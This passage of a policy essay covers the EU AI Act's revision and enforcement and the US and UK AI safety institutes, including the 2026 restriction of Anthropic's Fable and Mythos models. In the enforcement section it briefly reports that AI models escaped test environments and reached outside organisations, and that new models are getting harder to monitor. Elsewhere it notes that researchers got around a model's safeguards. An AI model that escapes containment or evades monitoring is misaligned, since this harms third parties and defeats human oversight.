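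Smaller signs may come sooner. The trustees can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and they contribute a closing commentary to its yearly *Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic (2026) first published in October. Outsiders would learn more from a commentary that named a decision the trustees had opposed than from several years without public disagreement, because trustees may stay quiet either because they agree with the founders or because they fear being overruled.

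## The European Union's AI Act and its revision

OpenAI and Anthropic could redesign their own boards, within limits, but no company can amend the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers AI in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, and the elected European Parliament both have to agree to them. Companies that want a different law have to persuade these three institutions. In July 2026, some companies got part of what they had asked for when an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk AI by 16 months, six days before they were due to apply.

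### A product safety law meets ChatGPT

The European Commission drafted the Act in 2021, modelling it on EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Those laws require manufacturers to show that a product is safe for its intended purpose before selling it. The AI Act also sorts AI by purpose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, credit scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other AI carries few obligations or none.

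A large language model has no single intended purpose, so it fitted the 2021 draft badly. One customer might use it to write birthday poems and another to rank job applicants. The draft would have put the burden on whoever turned the model into a ranking tool and very little on the developer, who knew far more about how the model worked. This suited developers, and OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Companies that built products on other companies' models had an interest in shifting more of the burden to the developers.

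National governments had begun to add general-purpose AI to the draft before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they left the details for later. ChatGPT made this gap obvious. In June 2023 Parliament voted to place binding duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. More than 150 executives, from companies including Renault, Siemens and Airbus, replied with an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness.

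### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and that the law regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

France and Germany each had a company they hoped would rival the American developers. Mistral AI had started in Paris that spring, with an adviser, Cédric O, who was a former French digital minister and had helped to organise the executives' letter. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, announced more than $500 million in funding the same month, with Bosch and SAP among its backers. Both companies argued for regulating applications instead of models, which is what their governments then proposed.

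This is good circumstantial evidence of commercial influence, but it doesn't show that the companies changed their governments' minds. A government that wants a domestic AI industry may oppose costly rules without prompting from companies. Italy joined in without a national champion of comparable size, which suggests that a general worry about falling behind also played a role.

Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to keep the rules binding but divide them into two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. At the time, GPT-4 was probably over that threshold,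 and Mistral's models were well under it.

The three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary, but the French and German companies initially fell outside the heavier tier. Developers could also demonstrate compliance by following a code that they would help to draft. This resembles what the three governments had wanted, except that the Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law. Companies in the lighter tier may not stay there, because the threshold is fixed and companies are training larger models.

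In February 2024 Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral. The deal embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as Europe's independent alternative to American technology. The Act's terms were already settled by then, and it came into force that August.

### Changing the rules without reopening the law

The AI Act gives the EU several ways to adjust the rules without passing a new law each time, because its drafters expected the technology to change faster than the legislation.

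The Commission can use delegated acts to change certain parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses or the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It must first consult experts from national governments, and either Parliament or the Council can block a change within a few months. Companies can respond to consultations but have no vote.

Technical standards involve companies much more directly. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and someone has to decide what that means for a CV-sorting tool. The Commission gave this job to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards for products ranging from plugs to playground equipment. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

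National standards bodies send experts to the AI standards committee and cast the votes. The work is slow and mostly unpaid, so employers who can afford to lend their staff are over-represented. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in early 2025 that just over half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. These people often know the systems best, but few outsiders follow the meetings where they decide how demanding the law will be in practice.

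An Advisory Forum has also advised on standards since June 2026. It has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. In November the members elected two chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The standards committee doesn't have to take the Forum's advice.

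Standards take years to write, so for general-purpose models the Act relies on a code of practice. Independent experts draft it, developers and others comment, and each developer chooses whether to sign. The Commission and a board of national representatives then assess whether the code is adequate. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### The code of practice, from draft to signature

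Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the code, under 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants sent written comments or voted on which questions the chairs should answer. The chairs had a reason to hear from developers, since only they would have to follow the code, but the workshops gave developers more chances to argue over details.

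The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Some provisions became weaker between drafts. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional and kept only four risks compulsory: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The third draft also only encouraged developers to publish their copyright policies, which earlier drafts had required.

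The final text reversed some of the earlier weakening. Signatories still have to assess the same four risks, but they must also follow a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights. The text also kept the requirement for outside evaluation of the most powerful models, although Google and Meta had attacked the drafts as burdensome. Developers are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The safety chapter's basic design comes from the companies' own safety frameworks, so much of it was familiar to several signatories.

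By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

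Mistral signed the code less than two years after opposing binding duties on models. It may have found the code mild enough to accept, or it may have wanted an easier relationship with its regulator. As Christoph notes, the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information.

### From "stop the clock" to the Digital Omnibus

A week before the final code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and they complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that there would be no pause or grace period.

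Four months later the Commission proposed a delay. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness guided the new Commission, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The standards bodies had also missed their deadlines. Kroet's *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describing the coming changes as "targeted amendments".

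Under the proposal of 19 November 2025, the high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems. Parliament and the Council replaced this condition with fixed dates. Parliament adopted the law in June 2026, the Council gave final approval at the end of that month, and the law took effect on 27 July.

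| | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **Machine-readable marking of AI content, for generators already on sale** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| **Ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes** | None | 2 December 2026 |
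| **Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The fixed dates for high-risk systems are the latest ones the Commission had proposed, so companies got the longest delay on offer, with a definite end date. In principle, the conditional version had the advantage of stating in advance what would bring the rules into effect. But it would have given company experts on the standards committee a reason to work slowly, and the Commission would have had to make a decision under heavy lobbying. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the rules will apply anyway unless lawmakers vote for another delay.

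The delay also removes more protection than the dates suggest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the omnibus, lets a type of system already on the market when the rules begin stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies to private employers in 2029 and beyond, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to comply in full. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later starting date extends it to another 16 months of products. In practice, many AI tools change often enough to lose the exemption.

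### What else the omnibus changed

Several other changes also loosen the rules. Companies have to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure could endanger someone. Relief designed for small firms now extends to somewhat larger ones. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission can suspend parts of the Act where existing laws protect people at least as well.

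Parliament and the Council also rejected parts of the Commission's proposal, which would have entirely removed companies' duty to train staff. It would also have ended registration for systems in a high-risk category that their suppliers judge harmless. Without a register, nobody outside the company would know that it had exempted itself. The final law keeps registration but shortens the form. Lawmakers also shortened the grace period for marking AI content, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

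The new ban on intimate deepfakes was not in the proposal either. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women without their consent, and the outcry came while the omnibus was already before Parliament. The ban covers realistic images of identifiable people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems made for the purpose, and to general tools that foreseeably produce such images because the supplier hasn't installed reasonable safeguards. The EU went from scandal to binding prohibition in under a year, which is very fast by its standards, because the subject was easy to agree on and the ban could be added to a law already under negotiation. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of sudden change quite well.

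The omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Office now supervises most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that run on a model developed by the system's supplier or another company in the same group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and finance. For the systems it supervises, the Office can carry out inspections, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines.

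Centralising supervision could well improve protection, because large developers can't seek out a friendly national regulator, as critics say they have done under EU privacy law. But Christoph warned before the law passed that the new duties would strain an office that was already short of staff. The European Union acknowledges the problem in the law's preamble, which says the Commission should give the Office enough money and permanent expert staff but doesn't bind the next budget.

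### Standards, lobbying or competitiveness

The official reason for the delay, that standards and national authorities were not ready, is well supported. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 countries had told the Commission who their main contact point for supervision would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Company lobbying seems unlikely to have caused these late notifications. Without standards, a company that tries to comply has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope that a regulator agrees, which is especially risky for a small firm without lawyers.

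However, the Commission was partly responsible for the lack of preparation it cited. The Act lets it write common specifications itself when standards are late, and it had also promised guidance on which systems count as high-risk, but both were late or missing. Delay was therefore one of several possible responses, and the cheapest for companies. The missing standards also can't explain the permanent changes, such as the softer training duty or the treatment of machinery, because waiting for standards requires only a temporary change.

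Lobbying explains some of this, but the gains went mainly to manufacturers, mid-sized firms and businesses that supply or use AI in areas like hiring, rather than to the biggest AI developers. Companies asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for most high-risk systems and 12 for those inside products. They also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models and did not get one. If the biggest developers had steered the revision, they would presumably have protected themselves first, but they ended up facing a stronger AI Office. American pressure is also a weak explanation. Donald Trump's administration had attacked EU technology rules and threatened tariffs over them, yet the part of the Act that most burdens American companies kept its timetable.

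The wider competitiveness agenda explains more of the revision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the AI changes were part of a larger package that also covered other digital laws. In April 2025, months before the companies' letter on AI, the EU had already passed a "stop-the-clock" law delaying sustainability reporting rules. The EU would probably have simplified the AI Act somewhat even if no AI company had sent a letter. But business groups had spent years arguing for the competitiveness agenda, so some of their influence came before the Act's revision began.

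The sequence of causes is fairly clear, though not how much each contributed. Missing standards made the original date hard to defend, the competitiveness agenda made postponement and cuts the preferred response, and company campaigns helped determine which cuts were made. The revision reduced protection for job applicants and borrowers, increased it for victims of deepfakes, and left the rules for the most powerful models about the same.

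In November 2025 more than 120 civil society organisations called the whole digital package, including the AI omnibus, "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Much of their anger concerned privacy law, which the Commission dealt with in a separate proposal, and lawmakers later reversed some of the AI changes the organisations opposed. Their complaint about the delay still stands, and the exemption for products already on sale strengthens it.

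In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real", so the EU has only delayed the problem. This is mostly right for hiring and credit tools, whose core requirements will be nearly the same in December 2027 as they would have been in 2026. But it understates the change for machinery makers, who now deal with a different law.

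### What the AI Office has enforced

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have a model taken off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion.

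The European Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough. This is a reasonable way for a small regulator to learn, but it also leaves the regulator relying on developers' goodwill. In June, about 40 of the 140 staff at the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

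Outside experts can fill part of the gap. A Scientific Panel of 60 specialists has advised the Office since June, as the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Rules for running model evaluations and fining procedures came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident less than two weeks before the enforcement powers took effect. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, called on the Office to be more active and complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

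On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than that suggests, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some developers did not, and Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

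Regnier, who had ruled out any pause the year before, now told AI companies to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his reminder on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the Office turned to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had got into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

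The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers doubt the Office's jurisdiction for this reason. The exemption assumes that a product can't harm the public while it is still in the laboratory, which is reasonable for an ordinary product such as a toy but not for a model that can attack other companies from inside a test environment.

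The Commission has two possible answers. The first is that the exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", which would include an agent loose on the internet. This argument looks weaker because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The second is that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays their account that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January.

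As of 6 December the Commission had not opened either investigation and had said only that it was assessing the replies. It had announced no fines or recalls under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. When it gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened its first case within months but fined nobody in the first year.

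Pour Demain and other groups have urged EU leaders to go further, in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the Office to follow its requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those declarations. If the Commission concludes that the research exemption protects the two companies, more staff won't solve the problem. The Commission can't remove the exemption by delegated act, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law again.

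## The American and British AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in November 2023 test advanced models, often before release, but only if the developer agrees. Unlike the EU's AI Office, they cannot demand documents from a developer or have its models taken off the market. Both governments renamed their institutes and narrowed their mandates in 2025. When the American government began to control the release of the most capable models in 2026, it relied mainly on other agencies.

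### Testing by permission

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce the government had created earlier that year with £100 million. Its staff were to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, social harms and signs that people could lose control of them, and to do their own safety research. Several leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should test models before release, but none took on a legal duty to provide their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that the institute was still struggling to get early access to some models.

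The American AI Safety Institute was a smaller operation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It followed an executive order in which President Joe Biden called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI. According to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online reference site, the institute had a budget of $10 million in March 2024 and made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, that August. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

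Biden's order also required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. It did not entitle the institute to examine a model, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived because they did not depend on the order's legal force. But they did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish test results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

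Suppose a developer gives an institute two weeks with a new model, and on the tenth day the testers discover that it will help a novice make a nerve agent. They can tell the developer and warn ministers, but they have no power to insist on another month, inspect the training data or postpone the launch. If they publish the finding against the developer's wishes, the developer may give them only one week with the next model, or no access at all.

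Developers have reasons to cooperate with the institutes. They get free testing by specialists, some of whom know secrets about weapons that a company can't learn, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the product. A developer that wants to fix a flaw will welcome hearing about it. The arrangement is weakest when fixing the flaw would be expensive, for example if the only good remedy were a long delay.

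An institute that relies on companies for access to their models will find it easiest to be frank about companies it doesn't need. The American institute published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Anyone can download those models, so the testers didn't have to ask DeepSeek for access. Politics also played a part, since by then the government had told the institute to look for dangers in foreign rivals' AI.

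### Two new names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science."

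| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Name in 2023** | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| **First mandate** | Test models for dangerous capabilities, social harms and loss of control; do safety research | Develop tests and guidance for safe, trustworthy AI; evaluate advanced models |
| **Name since 2025** | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| **New emphasis** | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign rivals' AI, help for industry |
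| **Removed** | Bias and freedom of speech | Safety as the stated purpose |
| **Unchanged** | Voluntary testing, no regulatory powers | Voluntary testing, place within NIST |

Kyle said the British institute's work would not change, and it mostly didn't. The institute kept testing models before release and studying how people might lose control of AI, a subject that has little to do with ordinary crime. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on loss of control.

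Secretary Lutnick described a sharper break. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had never set a mandatory standard. The new centre would study "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

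Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, thanks to support from lawmakers of both parties and from industry groups. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

The centre's first year fits MacKenzie's reading better. It kept its technical staff and agreements and continued testing. Its regular budget was still $10 million in 2026, plus half of a two-year $10 million loan. But Carvao was right about the priorities. Staff whose job is to be industry's friend in government will find it harder to report an unwelcome test result, especially in a department whose main purpose is economic growth.

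Commercial pressure probably contributed more to the wording of these changes than to the decision to make them. In the United States the cause was clearly an election, since Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI policy and did. In Britain the same Labour government was in office before and after the change. Its 2024 manifesto had promised to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill. Three days after Britain joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, Kyle renamed the institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers evidently wanted investment and good relations with Washington. They could also truthfully say that weapons and cyberattacks had been central to the institute's testing from the start.

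By 2026 the British institute had almost six times the American centre's funding of about $15 million and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute was also better connected, with a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who advises the prime minister on AI.

Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British testers and none by the Americans. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies choose what to include and some American findings may be classified.

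### The centre loses its place

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. This gave the American government a strong reason to examine new models, and CAISI was the obvious body to do it. But over the next ten weeks the administration removed CAISI's director, took down a page about the centre's agreements and stopped the centre from publishing.

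Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director of the American institute for four days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, though there is also a reasonable argument against letting someone who recently worked there oversee tests of its models. Chris Fall, a scientist who had not worked at Anthropic, replaced him.

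On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days, staff took the announcement down from NIST's website without being told why. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a fight among the Commerce Department, security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing, and aides who thought any regulation would slow American companies.

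The security officials won most of the argument. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency run the scheme. They need only consult the commerce secretary, and the order does not mention CAISI.

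One argument for this division of labour is that the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a small civilian office. But the definition covers only cyberattacks, so it would exclude a model that was bad at hacking but very good at explaining how to make a pathogen, even though CAISI's mandate includes biological weapons. Access before release would also come too late to catch a model that escapes during testing, as in the Hugging Face incident.

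A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked them to reconsider. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help American AI companies and researchers, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Budd defended public testing as good for business, so commercial interests don't always favour secrecy or weak oversight.

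### From 90 days to 30

Industry influence shows most clearly in the length of the access period. An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Trump had planned to sign the earlier draft on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, reportedly raised the objections that stopped the signing.

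Sean Cooksey of BGR Group called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought Sacks had lost the larger argument, since the rest of the order was almost unchanged. The government still decides which models are covered, and companies still feared that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* interprets the 30 days as a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation camps.

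No public evidence suggests that anyone had worked out how long the tests take. If the NSA can finish in three weeks, the cut did not reduce protection and saved companies two months of waiting. If it needs ten weeks, a fight about competitiveness removed two-thirds of the planned time. The government could find out by recording how long its first reviews last, but the order does not require it to reassess the length of the review period.

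### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both versions from all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

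The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence. Giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls such controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. This is a good example of conversion, since an export law had become a way to recall a product domestically.

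Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

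Anthropic later tested other models, including older and weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the opposing argument that an easy way around the model's safeguards could be a serious threat to national security, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without them. Both points can be right, since the flaw Amazon found may have been minor and officials with three days' experience of the model may have been unable to tell.

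Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the episode as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though at first only some American organisations got Mythos 5 back. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

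CAISI's role in the shutdown is hard to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the centre (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer found that the centre had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown but had little influence over the decision, which came from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

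According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order. The public has this assessment only from Anthropic, whose own product was being tested, because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing.

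Anthropic also promised to lend staff to government evaluators during tests, set aside computing power for them, and contribute tests that officials could use on other developers' models. A centre with $15 million a year could hardly afford these itself. It would then rely on Anthropic for staff and computing power, as well as for the model it was testing.

### Voluntary in name

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the new model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration approved a general release.

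The executive order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or preclearance. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Other firms have seen a competitor lose its best product for nearly three weeks, so they know the government can restrict a model without a licensing law.

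Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto" licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and controls the release date, without a statute from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

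Just Security gives a reason to doubt that this system will last. It argues that compulsory licensing needs a basis in law, that the executive order doesn't provide one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. Export-control law gave Commerce some legal basis in June, but nobody has tested in court whether that law extends this far. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and OpenAI agreed to a request. As long as companies prefer a short delay to suing the government, the system can work without a court's approval.

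The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it. In November, The Information reported that the government was still refusing to release information about it.

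Secrecy about the tests themselves is defensible, since publishing a list of cyberattack tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is much harder to defend secrecy about which models are covered, how long a review may take, and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two developers alike. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no obvious way to find out if it did.

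Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer could matter more to Britain than anything in its own institute's mandate. The June directive covered every foreign national, so British testers presumably lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else. They have always needed the consent of American companies to do their work, and may now need the American government's too.

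### Security, rivalry and votes

Fear of cyberattacks best explains the American shift on AI regulation in 2026. The administration had attacked regulation for a year, but it changed its position within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Most AI companies wanted less intervention than they got. Commercial pressure did reduce the access period from 90 days to 30, and it probably helped bring Anthropic's models back, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company.

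The government's dispute with Anthropic may explain why the first intervention was so harsh. The Center for American Progress points out that the government was fighting the company in court at the time. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that the dispute was not the whole explanation, because OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. Still, the government sent OpenAI a polite request before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas it gave Anthropic an order three days after Anthropic's launch.

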